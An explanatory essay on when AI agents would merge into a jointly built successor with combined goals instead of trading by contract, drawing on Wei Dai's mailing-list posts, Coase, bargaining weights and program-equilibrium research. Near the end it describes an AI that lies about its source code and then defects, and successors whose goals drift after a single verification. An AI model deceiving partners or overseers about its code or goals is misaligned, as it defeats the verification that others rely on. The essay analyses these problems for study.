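# When agents gain from merging into one instead of trading by contract

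## The choice between trading and merging

Two agents with different goals can often both do better by cooperating. They can trade, exchanging goods, services or promises while each keeps its own goals and resources. They can also merge, handing everything they control to a single new agent that pursues an agreed combination of their goals. People can do this only in a loose sense, but software agents might be able to do it literally. The question of when they would want to goes back to a short message that the computer engineer Wei Dai sent in July 2008 to SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI and the long-run future.

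*Trade or merge?* (Dai, 2008) starts with two corporations that want to cooperate. If they trade, they have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because each side knows things the other doesn't. If they merge, they avoid some of those problems but take on more agency costs, which are losses that arise because someone acting for another has different goals and so needs monitoring or extra pay to comply. Dai then considers two AIs, which could merge by building a third AI that tries to optimise a weighted average of their goals and transferring all their information and physical assets to it. He suspected that AIs would find this much more attractive than corporations find a corporate merger.

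### Coase's question about firms

Coase (1937), in *The Nature of the Firm*, asked why firms exist at all. Economists of his day described an economy coordinated by prices, in which labour and materials move to whichever use pays more until the difference disappears. Inside a company, however, a workman moves from department Y to department X because someone orders him to. If prices coordinate production so well, it is odd that so much of it is done under a boss's orders.

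His answer was that using the price mechanism has a cost. Someone has to find out the relevant prices, then negotiate and conclude a separate contract for each exchange. A long-term contract saves part of that expense, but the further ahead a buyer looks, the less he can specify what he will want. The contract therefore sets only the limits of what the supplier must do, and the buyer fills in the details later. (Such gaps also allow hold-up, where one party uses renegotiation to capture part of the return on an investment the other has already made.) Employment is a contract of this kind. The worker agrees, for pay, to obey an entrepreneur's directions "within certain limits", and that one agreement replaces a series of market contracts.

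Coase wrote of "marketing costs", now usually called transaction costs. The newer phrase does not appear in his 1937 article (Essential Scholars, 2023). It covers the costs of finding partners, bargaining, and writing, monitoring and enforcing agreements.

Coase also asked why, if organising production inside a firm saves money, one big firm doesn't carry out all production. He thought that as a firm grows, each additional transaction costs more to organise and the person in charge makes worse use of resources. A firm therefore expands until organising one more transaction internally costs as much as carrying it out on the open market, or as much as it would cost another firm to organise it.

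The size of firms therefore depends on how the cost of directing work inside a firm compares with the cost of trading in the market, and a new technology can lower both. Coase expected the telephone and the telegraph to enlarge firms by making it cheaper to direct work at a distance. He added in a footnote that the telephone might also make market dealings cheaper, in which case firms could shrink. The effect of AI is similarly ambiguous. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, think it likely that AI agents will substantially reduce transaction frictions by doing market research and checking prices on people's behalf, but they leave open how this will affect the size of firms.

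### Goals as numbers

Dai's version of merging averages two sets of goals using utility functions, the standard tool of decision theory. A utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. When an agent is unsure what an act will lead to, it multiplies each outcome's number by its probability and adds up the results. The total is the act's expected utility, and on this account a rational agent picks the act with the highest total.

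*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) uses a cake to show how one machine could act for two people. Alice and Bob each get a utility of 0 from no cake, 20 from half and 30 from all of it. A robot can give the whole cake to Alice, give it all to Bob, or split it equally between them.

Suppose the robot maximises a weighted sum of the two utilities, with weight *w* on Alice and 1 − *w* on Bob:

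*w* × (Alice's utility) + (1 − *w*) × (Bob's utility)

The bargaining weights set how much each original agent's goals count in the joint successor's objective. If Alice's weight is *w* and Bob's is 1 − *w*, giving Alice the whole cake scores 30*w*, giving it to Bob scores 30(1 − *w*), and halving it scores 20 whatever the weights are. So the successor halves the cake if *w* is between one third and two thirds. It gives Alice the whole cake if *w* is higher and Bob the whole cake if *w* is lower.

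The weights only have meaning relative to the scales of the two utility functions, so equal weights don't necessarily treat Alice and Bob equally. If Alice doubled all her utilities, her own choices would stay the same, but the robot would behave as before only if her weight were halved relative to Bob's.

The deals Alice and Bob will accept depend on their disagreement point, which is what each gets if they make no deal. Suppose that without a deal they scramble for the cake, and that Alice getting it, Bob getting it, and the cake ending up on the floor are equally likely. Each then expects one third of 30, or 10. Halving the cake gives each of them 20, so both prefer it to scrambling. Giving it all to Alice leaves Bob with 0, so he would refuse.

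They could also toss a coin between halving the cake and giving it all to Alice. Her expected utility would then be 25 and Bob's 10. Bob expects the same 10 from the scramble, so this is the most Alice can get him to agree to. If he expected more from the scramble, her maximum would be lower.

### Why an efficient deal maximises a weighted sum

The new agent is given a weighted sum of the two agents' utilities for reasons of efficiency. A deal is efficient (economists say Pareto-optimal) if no other available deal would make one party better off without making the other worse off. Two agents who settle for an inefficient deal forgo a possible gain, and under fairly mild conditions every efficient deal maximises some weighted sum of their utilities.

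Each available deal can be represented as a point on a graph, with Alice's expected utility on the horizontal axis and Bob's on the vertical axis. If the two can agree to a lottery between deals, they can reach any point on the straight line between two reachable points by choosing the odds. The set of reachable points is therefore convex. An efficient point lies on the edge of this set, with no reachable point both above it and to its right. Because the set is convex, there is a straight line through the efficient point that has the whole set on one side and slopes downward or, at the extremes, is horizontal or vertical. Its slope gives the weights on Alice's and Bob's utilities. Every point on the line has the same weighted sum, and no reachable point has a higher one.

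This is a textbook result, but *Characterizing Pareto Optima* (Che, Kim and colleagues, 2020) points out that the converse is false, because an outcome can maximise a weighted sum without being efficient. If Bob's weight is zero, the successor can maximise the sum and still waste something Bob wanted, without benefiting Alice. Strictly positive weights prevent such waste, but then some efficient deals no longer maximise any permitted sum. Che and colleagues solve both problems by maximising in rounds. For example, the successor could first do the best it can for Alice, then choose among the tied options by maximising a sum that gives everyone positive weight. They prove that such sequences, if they end with a round in which everyone has positive weight, produce all the efficient outcomes and no others.

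Whether two agents agree to merge can depend on whether their successor may choose between their goals by lottery. *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, a follow-up message from September 2008 (Dai, 2008), describes one AI that wants to turn the universe into paperclips and another that wants to turn it into staples. Each gets a utility of 1 if at least 60% of the accessible universe becomes its favourite item, and 0 otherwise. At most one can succeed, and both fail if they fight a ruinous war or take half the universe each. A successor that maximised the sum of their utilities would pursue whichever goal had the better chance of success, even if the odds were 99% against 98%. If the AIs knew those odds beforehand, the one with the slightly worse chance would never agree to merge.

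A coin toss would give each of them nearly an even chance. But Dai argued that an agent which maximises expected utility never strictly prefers a coin toss to both of its possible outcomes. With suitable weights, the successor could be indifferent between the toss and its outcomes, but it would then have no reason to toss. Critch and Russell avoid this problem by assuming that the agent can choose at random between complete plans at the start and then stick to the one it draws. In Dai's example, this amounts to the two AIs tossing the coin and then building the winner's successor. An agreement to merge may therefore have to include a lottery as well as a set of weights.

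The other condition is that the agents have the same beliefs. In Dai's July message, the successor would combine the two AIs' prior probabilities linearly, just as it combines their utilities. By September he had found a case where this goes wrong. Two AIs find a safe, and trying a combination costs a dollar. Each values the contents at 3 and the best alternative use of the dollar at 2, and each is 90% sure of a different combination. On its own, each would try its combination, because it expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 from doing so. A merged AI with averaged beliefs would give each combination a probability of 45%, expect only 1.35 from trying either one, and leave the safe alone. The original AIs can foresee this and would refuse to merge.

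Critch and Russell worked out what an efficient successor does instead. In the cake example, suppose Alice is 90% sure the cake will turn out red and Bob is 90% sure it will turn out green, though neither cares about the colour. Both would like a robot that gives the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green, because each then expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, compared with 20 from halving it. No fixed weights can give both of them an expected 27.

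The robot has to update the weights as it observes evidence, multiplying each person's weight by the probability that person had assigned to the observation. If both weights start at 0.5 and the cake is red, Alice's becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Alice now has 90% of the total weight, which is above the two-thirds threshold, so she gets the cake. In effect, the two have bet on whether the cake is red, and the robot settles the bet. When they have the same beliefs from the start, both weights change by the same factor and their ratio stays the same, so a sum with fixed weights is efficient.

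All of this applies to trade as much as to merging, because it describes only the outcome of a good deal. Two agents could reach exactly the same division of the cake by signing a contract or by building a successor to carry it out, so the choice between the two is a separate one.

### The range of arrangements

Dai contrasted trading with merging, but agents can cooperate in several ways, which differ in who controls the assets and whose goals the assets serve.

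| Arrangement | Who controls the assets | Whose goals they serve |
|---|---|---|
| Spot trade (a single, immediate exchange) | Each agent controls what it holds before and after the swap | Each agent's own |
| Enforceable contract | Each agent, within terms that a court or other enforcer upholds | Each agent's own, within those terms |
| Informal long-term relationship | Each agent, with an eye to future dealings | Each agent's own |
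| Shared arbiter | Each agent, except where the arbiter decides a dispute | Each agent's own, subject to the arbiter's rulings |
| Common ownership | One owner | The owner's, so far as the owner can get others to comply; those who work with the assets keep their own goals |
| Value fusion | The joint successor | The agreed combination of the original agents' goals |

The last two rows are easy to confuse because people call both "mergers". When two companies merge, the shares change hands and one board takes charge of the factories, patents and bank accounts, but the employees still want the same things. An engineer from the first company still cares about her salary, her career and perhaps her old colleagues, and her new managers still have to give her reasons to do what the merged company needs.

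Coase treated obedience as the defining feature of employment, but the employee agrees to follow directions only within limits. He noted that a contract without limits would be voluntary slavery, which the law would not enforce. Even that contract would give someone control only over the person's actions and leave their wishes unchanged. Value fusion leaves no employee with separate wishes, because the joint successor has the combined goals as its own and the original agents no longer hold any resources to pursue anything else.

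### Dai's argument

Set out as separate steps, the case that Dai made for merging among AIs has five premises:

1. Trade carries recurring costs. The parties must bargain, they must enforce their contracts, and they miss opportunities because some information stays hidden.
2. Merging avoids some of these costs.
3. When human organisations merge, they take on agency costs, and these are permanent, because the people inside the merged organisation go on having goals of their own.
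4. When AIs merge, they need only one verification. While the new AI is under construction, each original AI checks that it will in fact try to optimise the agreed utility function.
5. Verifying a new agent in this way is easier than verifying an existing one, that is, than proving what source code an AI already in operation is running.

The third premise explains why corporations often prefer to trade, and the fourth why AIs might not. If the successor has the agreed goals, nobody has to supervise it or pay it to comply. The fifth premise explains why two AIs that can verify a successor could not just verify each other and then trade in full confidence. An AI already in operation might show its partner one program while running another, but two AIs that build a third together can both watch what goes into it.

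Dai concluded from these premises that merging is a more attractive option for AIs than for human organisations. Dai also concluded, more tentatively, that if the analysis is correct, any society of AIs may voluntarily merge into a singleton, which *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This singleton would maximise a weighted average of the utility functions of all the AIs that formed it.

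Dai also considered minds that cannot merge in this way but can rewrite themselves. A group of them could agree to all adopt the same combined utility function. He thought this should work just as well, provided that someone, such as a trusted third party, can verify and enforce the agreement. He noted that the process might then stop one step short of a singleton, because once only two such groups remain, there is no third party to enforce an agreement between them.

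He anticipated the objection that the argument seems to treat every intelligence as a process that optimises for something, a view he had earlier argued against. He replied that an AI might first deal with any goals that do not fit this description, such as answering philosophical questions, and that one could then regard its work on the remaining goals as optimisation. It is unsettled whether the description fits the AI systems of the 2020s. Hadfield and Koh cite experiments in which language models behave much like expected-utility maximisers, and other work that disputes whether the models have stable preferences at all.

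Dai returned to the idea in 2019 with a broader claim. In *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, he argued that AIs would probably coordinate with one another more easily and on a larger scale than humans can, and gave merging utility functions as one example of how they might do it.

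## Why merging adds nothing when contracts are perfect

Suppose two agents could bind themselves to any course of action, at no cost and with no way of backing out. Signing a contract would then produce the same result as building a joint successor, because the agents could promise to do whatever the successor would do with their resources, and they would have to keep those promises.

Dai made a version of this point in 2009. Others thinking about cooperation between AIs were assuming that each AI could know the other's source code for certain. Dai proposed assuming instead that the AIs could securely build a joint successor running a program they had agreed on. He conjectured that any cooperation possible under one assumption would be possible under the other. He reasoned that AIs that knew each other's code would probably all rewrite themselves to use the same decision procedure, and that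 a set of machines running one procedure can be regarded as a single machine spread over several places. Either technology would let AIs enforce agreements without a court or other trusted third party.

Readers of his proposal then turned the conjecture into two games that can be compared exactly.

### The merge game and the source-code game

Both games are built on an ordinary game, such as the prisoner's dilemma. Alice and Bob each choose to cooperate or defect, and their payoffs (Alice's first) are as follows.

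| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Alice defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Bob cooperates, Alice gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If he defects, she gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. So she does better by defecting either way, and so does Bob. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no player can gain by changing only its own choice. Each of them gets 1, but both would get 3 if they both cooperated.

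In the merge game, each player submits a joint plan, which specifies what both players will do, and a fallback, which specifies what that player will do if the plans differ. If the plans match, they are carried out. Suppose Alice and Bob both submit the plan "both cooperate" with the fallback "defect". They get 3 each. If Alice switches to the plan "Alice defects, Bob cooperates", the plans no longer match, so Bob defects and she gets at most 1.

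In the source-code game, each player submits a program that reads the other player's program and then chooses an action. As *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) describes, the game must either permit only programs that are guaranteed to stop or assign a default move, such as defecting, to any program that never stops. It also helps if each program has access to its own code, although a programmer can do without this by writing a quine, a program that can reproduce its own text. Alice and Bob can both submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. As before, they get 3 each, and a player who submits anything else gets at most 1.

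Real agents would have to transfer their resources to the machine that carries out the plan, a step the merge game skips. Dai argued that adding this step changes nothing, because the agents can program the machine to play their fallbacks if either fails to make the transfer.

### Why both games support the same deals

Both games support exactly the outcomes that give each player at least its security level, the payoff it can guarantee itself whatever the other does. In the prisoner's dilemma above, each player's security level is 1, because defecting guarantees at least 1 and no strategy guarantees more.

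One half of the proof shows that no equilibrium can give a player less than her security level. Suppose Alice expected less. In the merge game, she could submit a plan that Bob has not submitted, with her safest strategy as the fallback. In the source-code game, she could submit a program that ignores Bob's code and plays her safest strategy. Either change would guarantee her at least her security level, so the original choices could not have been an equilibrium.

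The other half shows that every outcome meeting the condition is an equilibrium of both games. Take any plan that gives each player at least its security level. In the merge game, both players submit this plan, and each chooses as its fallback the strategy that keeps the other's payoff as low as possible, even if this lowers its own. A player who submits a different plan faces that punishment and gets no more than its security level, so it gains nothing. In the source-code game, each player submits a program that carries out that player's part of the plan if the other program matches it and otherwise plays the same punishment.

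This half depends on von Neumann's minimax theorem. Alice's security level is the most she can guarantee without knowing Bob's strategy. The theorem shows that, in any finite two-player game where players can randomise, Bob has a punishment that holds her to this amount even if she knows the punishment and chooses her best reply.

The first version of the merge game was slightly weaker than the source-code game, because its plans gave each player a separate strategy and could not make both act on the same coin toss. Dai's two AIs, one wanting paperclips and the other staples, need a shared toss to decide which gives way. If each tossed its own coin, half the time they would both insist or both give way.

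Programs can produce a shared toss without outside help. Each AI picks 0 or 1 at random and writes it into its copy of the common program. Each copy checks that the other is identical apart from the number, then adds the two numbers. If the sum is even, both AIs make paperclips, and if it is odd, they make staples. Neither AI can influence the odds, because whichever number it picks, the other's number is equally likely to make the sum odd or even. The same method can produce other odds if the AIs pick from a larger range of numbers and use the remainder after division.

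The AIs must reveal their programs simultaneously, or use cryptography to the same effect, because an AI that saw the other's number first could choose its own to its advantage. If the joint plan in the merge game can be a lottery over pairs of actions, the two games support the same outcomes.

For Alice and Bob, these include many besides mutual cooperation. They could toss a coin to decide whether both cooperate or Alice defects while Bob cooperates, giving her an expected 4 and him 1.5. If the chance that both cooperate were only one third, she would expect 4⅓ and he would expect 1, which is his security level. That is Alice's best deal, because any better one would leave Bob below that level. Mutual defection also qualifies, since it gives each of them 1.

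### Contracts written as programs

The source-code game had already appeared in academic work. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the idea of program equilibrium in 2004, and *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) restates it formally. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in which the players choose programs instead of actions, so neither player could get a higher payoff by submitting a different program while the other's stays the same.

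Tennenholtz also proved which payoffs such equilibria can reach. As *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) states the result, they are the payoffs that the players can produce by randomising independently and that give each player at least what it could get if the others punished it as harshly as possible. With two players, the second condition is the same security-level condition as before, but the players no longer have a shared coin toss.

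The programs used to prove the result are fragile. A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself will defect against one that differs by a single irrelevant character, and Cooper and colleagues point out that two communities could easily write slightly different versions. This would prevent strangers from cooperating even when both were willing, but it matters less to agents who negotiate a shared text first, as parties to a contract do.

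One remedy is DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), a program that searches all proofs up to some maximum length for one showing that its opponent will cooperate with it. Duclaux and colleagues explain that two copies of DupocBot cooperate if the maximum length is large enough, even though each seems to need a proof about the other that depends on a proof about itself.

The reason is Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. If a formal system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, the system can prove the statement itself. Here the statement is that both copies cooperate. If this statement had a short enough proof, both copies would find the proof and cooperate, which would make the statement true. A version of the theorem for proofs of limited length shows that such a proof exists.

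Proofs about a large neural network may be impossible to find, so Cooper and colleagues study programs that simulate their opponent instead. The simplest version cooperates unconditionally with a small probability, say 5%. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent and cooperates only if the simulated opponent does. When two such programs meet, each simulation may start another, but eventually the 5% chance comes up, the chain ends, and both cooperate. A program that always defects against one of them gets 5 in 5% of cases and 1 in the rest, an average of 1.2, compared with 3 for cooperating.

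Simulation gets harder with more players. A program that simulates two others, each of which simulates two more, will usually start simulations faster than it finishes them. The program may also be unable to tell whom to punish. Cooper and colleagues give a three-player example in which everyone gets 6 if all cooperate, but player 2 can get 11 by defecting alone. To keep her below 6, player 3 must also defect and player 1 must take 3 from her, leaving her with 5. But if player 1 sees player 2 defect in a simulation, player 2 may only be punishing player 3 for an earlier defection.

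Cooper and colleagues solve both problems by giving the programs a shared source of random numbers. The programs can then reach any feasible set of payoffs that gives every player strictly more than the punishment level. Cooper and colleagues also prove that, without shared randomness, programs that rely on simulation cannot reach all the payoffs that Tennenholtz's programs can.

All of these results assume that agents can read each other's programs in full. Duclaux and colleagues relax this assumption by giving each program only a belief about its opponent, meaning a probability for each program the opponent might be. The game is the source-code game when the belief identifies the true program with certainty, and the ordinary prisoner's dilemma when the belief contains no information. In their experiments between these extremes, greater transparency increased both the cooperation that an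 equilibrium could sustain and the cooperation that emerged in a simulated population where more successful programs spread.

Hadfield and Koh suggest that one way AI agents may differ from people is that they can act on another agent's source code, which allows forms of commitment that people lack. That would help AIs merge, but it would also help them trade.

### A contract as a compromise between goals

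For an efficient contract, there are also weights that would make a joint successor do the same thing, as Diffractor notes in *Unifying Bargaining Notions (2/2)*. If Alice and Bob contract to cooperate, they do what a successor would do if it put a weight between 0.4 and 0.6 on Alice's payoff and the rest on Bob's. Mutual cooperation scores 3 whatever the weights are. Letting Alice defect alone scores 5 times her weight, which is more than 3 only if her weight is above 0.6. Similarly, letting Bob defect alone scores more than 3 only if Alice's weight is below 0.4.

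At a weight of exactly 0.6, the successor is indifferent between the two outcomes. Every efficient deal that gives Alice more than 3 and Bob at least 1 corresponds to this one weight, and the deals differ only in the odds of the lottery. To get such a deal from a successor, Alice would have to bargain with Bob over those odds, just as she would over the terms of a contract.

According to the Coase theorem, if people can bargain and trade at low enough cost, they will reach an efficient outcome no matter who initially holds the rights. Agents who can contract at no cost therefore already act as if they had merged. When contracting is costly, they maximise a compromise between their goals only within the limits those costs impose, and Coase thought that real transaction costs were rarely low enough to ignore.

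### Learning agents that can sign contracts

*Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) tested binding contracts on agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. There, a contract is a rule that transfers reward between agents depending on what they do. One agent proposes it and any other can veto it. If everyone accepts, the agents can still act as they like, but the transfers are automatic and unavoidable.

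They illustrate this with a prisoner's dilemma in which both agents get −1 if they cooperate and −2 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 0 and its victim −3. Under their contract, a defector pays the other agent 1.5. If only one defects, each ends up with −1.5, so each agent does better by cooperating whatever the other does. A payment of 2.5 would do the same for Alice and Bob. If only one of them defected, each would get 2.5, which is less than the 3 the defector would get by cooperating and more than the 1 the cooperator would get by defecting.

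Christoffersen and colleagues prove that this works in general if all agents can observe everything that happens, the range of possible contracts is wide enough, and only one agent may make proposals. Every equilibrium then maximises the agents' total reward, provided it does not rest on threats an agent would not want to carry out.

The experiments trained groups of two, four and eight agents on five games, with five runs of each. Two were one-move games, the prisoner's dilemma and a game of contributing to a common fund. In Harvest, agents pick apples that grow back faster when other apples are nearby. Each agent gains by picking too many, even though this slows regrowth for everyone. In Cleanup, apples grow only if someone clears waste from a river, which earns no reward in itself. In Emergency Merge, an ambulance is stuck behind a line of slower cars. The ambulance loses 100 for every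 time step it is delayed and each car loses 1, so the cars have little reason to let it through unless it pays them.

Each contract had only one number to set. In Cleanup, for example, the other agents paid an agent between 0 and 0.2 for each piece of waste it removed.

The most informative comparison was with a single controller that chose every agent's actions to maximise their total reward, much as a joint successor would. In the prisoner's dilemma, agents with contracts reached the highest possible total in groups of every size. But in Cleanup with four or eight agents, a standard learning algorithm did poorly with contracts, probably because the agents struggled to learn the best response to each contract.

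Christoffersen and colleagues therefore trained the agents in two stages. The agents first practised under randomly drawn contracts to learn what each contract was worth to them, then learned which contracts to propose and accept. Agents trained this way at least matched the single controller in Harvest, Cleanup and Emergency Merge, and often beat it. The exception was Harvest with two agents, who had so much room that they rarely got in each other's way. There, agents trained separately without contracts did best. In the common-fund game, the single controller beat the two-stage method but not the standard algorithm with contracts.

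Contracts sometimes did better than joint control, although in theory they can at best equal it. The likely reason is that the joint controller had to learn about every combination of actions, and eight agents with two actions each have 256 combinations. A perfectly trained controller would have done at least as well as the contracts.

The experiments support the benchmark, but they share its main assumption that agents can't break contracts. The researchers designed the contracts by hand and enforced them by changing the agents' rewards directly. The results are evidence that self-interested learners can find good contracts when enforcement is free and certain, but they don't show whether AI agents could obtain such enforcement for themselves.

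### Choosing a deal and enforcing it

In the same theorem, the agent that makes the proposal takes the whole gain. Suppose only Alice can propose a contract to Bob. Their best total is 6, and Bob gets 1 if he refuses, so she can offer to cooperate if he pays her 2 for signing. She ends up with 5 and he gets 1, no more than he would get without a deal. Christoffersen and colleagues acknowledge that this is unfair, but letting several agents make proposals can reduce the total, because an agent may then choose its contract partly to strengthen its position for when someone else makes an offer.

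Perfect enforcement therefore does not determine which deal the agents will make. Even without side payments, Alice and Bob could settle on any efficient deal from the one that gives her 4⅓ and him 1 to the one that gives him 4⅓ and her 1. Suppose each insists on getting 4 and leaving the other 1.5. Either deal could be enforced perfectly, but in the merge game their plans don't match, so both fall back on defecting and get 1 each. The same thing happens in the source-code game if each submits a program that accepts only that agent's preferred deal.

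Binding commitments can even make the division harsher, because agents can use them for threats as well as promises. In the cake example, Alice and Bob each expected 10 from a scramble. Suppose Bob could also make sure the cake ends up on the floor. Alice's security level would then be 0, and the merge game would have equilibria in which she accepts less than 10 because Bob's fallback is to ruin the cake. Her security level therefore guarantees her less than she would get if both of them walked away.

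Dai treated bargaining as a separate problem and proposed merging only as a replacement for courts. He has since argued that among people, enforcement is usually the bigger obstacle. He blames the shirking, empire-building and office politics in large companies on the lack of any way to enforce an agreement to stop. Others have answered with cases where the hard part is agreeing on who gets or does what, such as two children fighting over a toy or a couple arguing about who should do the dishes.

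AI agents will not necessarily be better at bargaining. Hadfield and Koh note that a person often gains by sending a negotiator who is less eager than they are to reach a deal, and that AI negotiators can in principle be given almost any preferences. If everyone chose a tough negotiator, this could start a race to the bottom in which the possible gains are lost. They also cite experiments in which some AI agents got much better deals than others. Agreement is harder still when each side has private information about what it would accept. Two AIs that plan to merge by building a successor still face the same problem when they choose their bargaining weights and the odds of any lottery.

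Merging can therefore be better than trading only if the available contracts have a specific defect that a joint successor would avoid. For example, they might take too many resources to enforce repeatedly, or leave out events that nobody foresaw. *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well* objects that AIs may have no explicit utility functions to combine, and compares reading another AI's source code to people trying to coordinate by looking at each other's MRI scans. If that is right, AIs would have trouble writing contracts as programs, but also agreeing on a successor's goals and checking that it had them.

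## The cost of verifying and enforcing, once or repeatedly

Enforcing real contracts takes resources, and agents must spend them again on every deal. Dai expected merging to save most of these resources, because the original agents check their successor once, while they are building it. Whether this makes merging worthwhile depends on how many resources the check takes, how long the savings last, and whether the check can work at all.

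### When a one-off cost is worth paying

Suppose trading under contract costs Alice and Bob a total of *k* per period, including bargaining, monitoring and enforcement. Merging costs them *F* once, to design the successor, check it and hand over their resources. The merged agent then costs *m* per period to run, since it still has to coordinate its parts. A cost one period later counts *d* times as much, where *d* is between 0 and 1.

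If the dealings go on indefinitely, contracting costs *k* + *kd* + *kd*² and so on, which adds up to *k*/(1 − *d*). Merging costs *F* + *m*/(1 − *d*). Merging is therefore cheaper when

*F* < (*k* − *m*)/(1 − *d*)

With *k* = 2, *m* = 0.5 and *d* = 0.95, merging saves 1.5 per period, and the total savings are worth 1.5/0.05 = 30. Alice and Bob should merge if they can do it for less than 30. If *d* is 0.8, the total is only 1.5/0.2 = 7.5.

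The discount can reflect doubt about the future as well as impatience. If Alice and Bob don't mind waiting, but there is a 5% chance after each period that they will never deal again, *d* is also 0.95 and they can expect 20 periods of dealings. With a 20% chance, they can expect only five. A longer relationship gives them more time to recover the cost of merging.

Frequent dealings have a similar effect. Suppose each period is a year and each contract costs 2. If Alice and Bob make four contracts a year instead of one, *k* rises to 8. If *m* stays at 0.5, the threshold rises from 30 to 150. Two AIs that made thousands of contracts with each other a day could justify a very expensive merger, unless each contract cost them almost nothing.

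But each deal might cost the agents almost nothing. Hadfield and Koh expect AI agents to make it much cheaper to find partners and settle terms, which would lower *k*. At *k* = 0.8 the threshold is only 6, and once *k* is below *m*, merging is never worthwhile, even if it is free. Dai's argument therefore works only if AI cuts the cost of merging by more than it cuts the gains from merging.

Alice and Bob may also not know how long they will keep trading. If merging costs 10, it is worthwhile when *d* is 0.95 but not when *d* is 0.8. They could trade for a year and then decide. Waiting costs them at most the 1.5 they would have saved that year, but they may be unable to undo a merger.

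### Building the successor under joint supervision

The calculation assumes that a single check is possible, but an AI can send its partner one program and run another. Dai raised this problem in "prove your source code", which *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* lists as a message sent to SL4 on 14 July 2008, two days before he wrote about merging in "trade or merge?".

Tim Freeman, another contributor to the list, proposed a way round this. Suppose Alice, now an AI, wants to prove to Bob that she runs a certain program:

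1. Alice agrees to let a new machine replace her.
2. Alice and Bob both monitor the manufacture of this machine, and both see that it will run the program.
3. Once the machine is complete, Alice shuts down and gives it all her resources.

Bob never learns what code the old Alice was running, but he no longer needs to, because he watched the agent that now controls her resources being built.

In 2009 Dai adapted this procedure for merging by having Bob also shut down in the last step and give his resources to the new machine, which runs a program they agreed on beforehand. Dai called the technology "secure joint construction". Alice and Bob can negotiate the program over any channel, because each only has to trust their own inspection of the machine, not what the other says about itself.

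Freeman's procedure supports the premise that a new agent is easier to verify than an existing one, but it weakens the argument for merging that Dai based on that premise. An existing AI that can't prove what code it runs can have itself rebuilt under supervision, and its partner can then trust it in later trades. Dai acknowledged that rebuilding an agent to trade and rebuilding agents to merge depend on the same technology. If so, the difficulty of verifying existing agents is a reason to rebuild them, and merging is only one way to do that.

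One verification is enough only if the successor keeps its goals. The standard argument that it would is that an agent maximising a particular sum has a reason not to adopt a different goal, because it expects to do worse by that sum if it does. But this assumes that the agent foresees the effects of any change to itself, and the goals of a system that keeps learning could drift without it choosing to change them. By then the original agents have shut down, so nobody with their goals is left to repeat the check.

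### Who hands over first

Even if Alice and Bob have perfectly verified the successor, each takes a risk by transferring resources to it first. If Alice goes first, Bob might keep his own resources and exploit a machine that was supposed to serve them both. One reader of Dai's 2009 proposal compared this to two people on the telephone agreeing to hang up on the count of three.

Dai's solution was to write the successor's program so that neither of them loses anything by transferring. The program has three parts:

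- If both transfer, the successor carries out the deal they agreed on.
- If only Alice transfers, it acts exactly as Alice would have acted.
- If only Bob transfers, it acts exactly as Bob would have acted.

In the prisoner's dilemma from the previous section, mutual cooperation gives each player 3 and mutual defection gives each 1. If both players transfer their resources to the successor, it cooperates on behalf of both. Suppose Alice transfers and Bob does not. The successor plays Alice's move and defects, as she would have done. Bob does best by defecting too, so each side gets 1, the same as if Alice had kept her resources. If Bob does transfer, Alice gets 3 by transferring as well. So Alice never does worse by transferring and sometimes does better, and the same is true of Bob, regardless of who goes first.

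Others suggested handing over the resources a little at a time, so that each agent could stop if the other did. One reader of Dai's 2009 proposal replied that this added little. If going first puts some of Alice's resources at risk, a gradual transfer only reduces the amount at risk. If it puts none at risk, she may as well transfer everything at once. Some resources are also hard to divide, such as a privilege that a third party has granted.

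The protocol makes verification harder. Alice has to check both the part of the program that acts for the two of them and the part that would act for her alone, which must be as competent as she is and know what she knows. Both also have to be sure that a transfer is complete. If Bob hands over his factories but secretly keeps a stockpile, or another agent that remains loyal to him, the successor will treat him as a full partner although he can still work against it.

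### Objections to joint verification

Freeman and Dai wrote as if reading an agent's source code would reveal what it wants. That might be true of a hand-written program with an explicit utility function, but modern AI systems are neural networks, which developers produce by training. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) explains that training sets the values of hundreds of billions to trillions of numerical weights and doesn't give developers lines of code they could debug. Alice and Bob could watch every step of the training and confirm every weight, and still not know what goals the trained system has.

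Alice and Bob also face this problem before construction starts, because they need to know which goals to combine. In the 2019 discussion of Dai's ideas, one critic argued that an AI might behave like a utility maximiser while its utility function lay somewhere inside a neural network, in a form hard to write down.

Dai replied that nobody would need to write it down. The AIs could isolate the part of each network that encodes the utility function, then train a successor on a weighted average of the two parts' outputs. He accepted that they would probably have to look inside those parts to choose the weights.

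Dai's second reply was that even if some AIs' goals are too entangled with the rest of the network to isolate, there should be other AIs that are nearly as intelligent and do have separable goals. Those AIs could merge, coordinate better and outcompete the rest. This argument is about which AIs would eventually prevail, so it doesn't help two AIs that can't separate their goals now. It also assumes that making goals separable doesn't reduce capability much. If the most capable designs are the most entangled, their lead could outweigh the benefits of merging.

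An AI can also lie about which program it is running. *Proof of Collusion* includes an example from a participant called Nisan, in which an AI writes a cooperative program much like DupocBot, presents it as its own source code, and then defects when its partner cooperates. Everything the AI proves about the program is true, but it is not running that program. Nisan thought an AI could show which program it was running by combining several measures, including secure areas on its chips and audits of the factories that make them.

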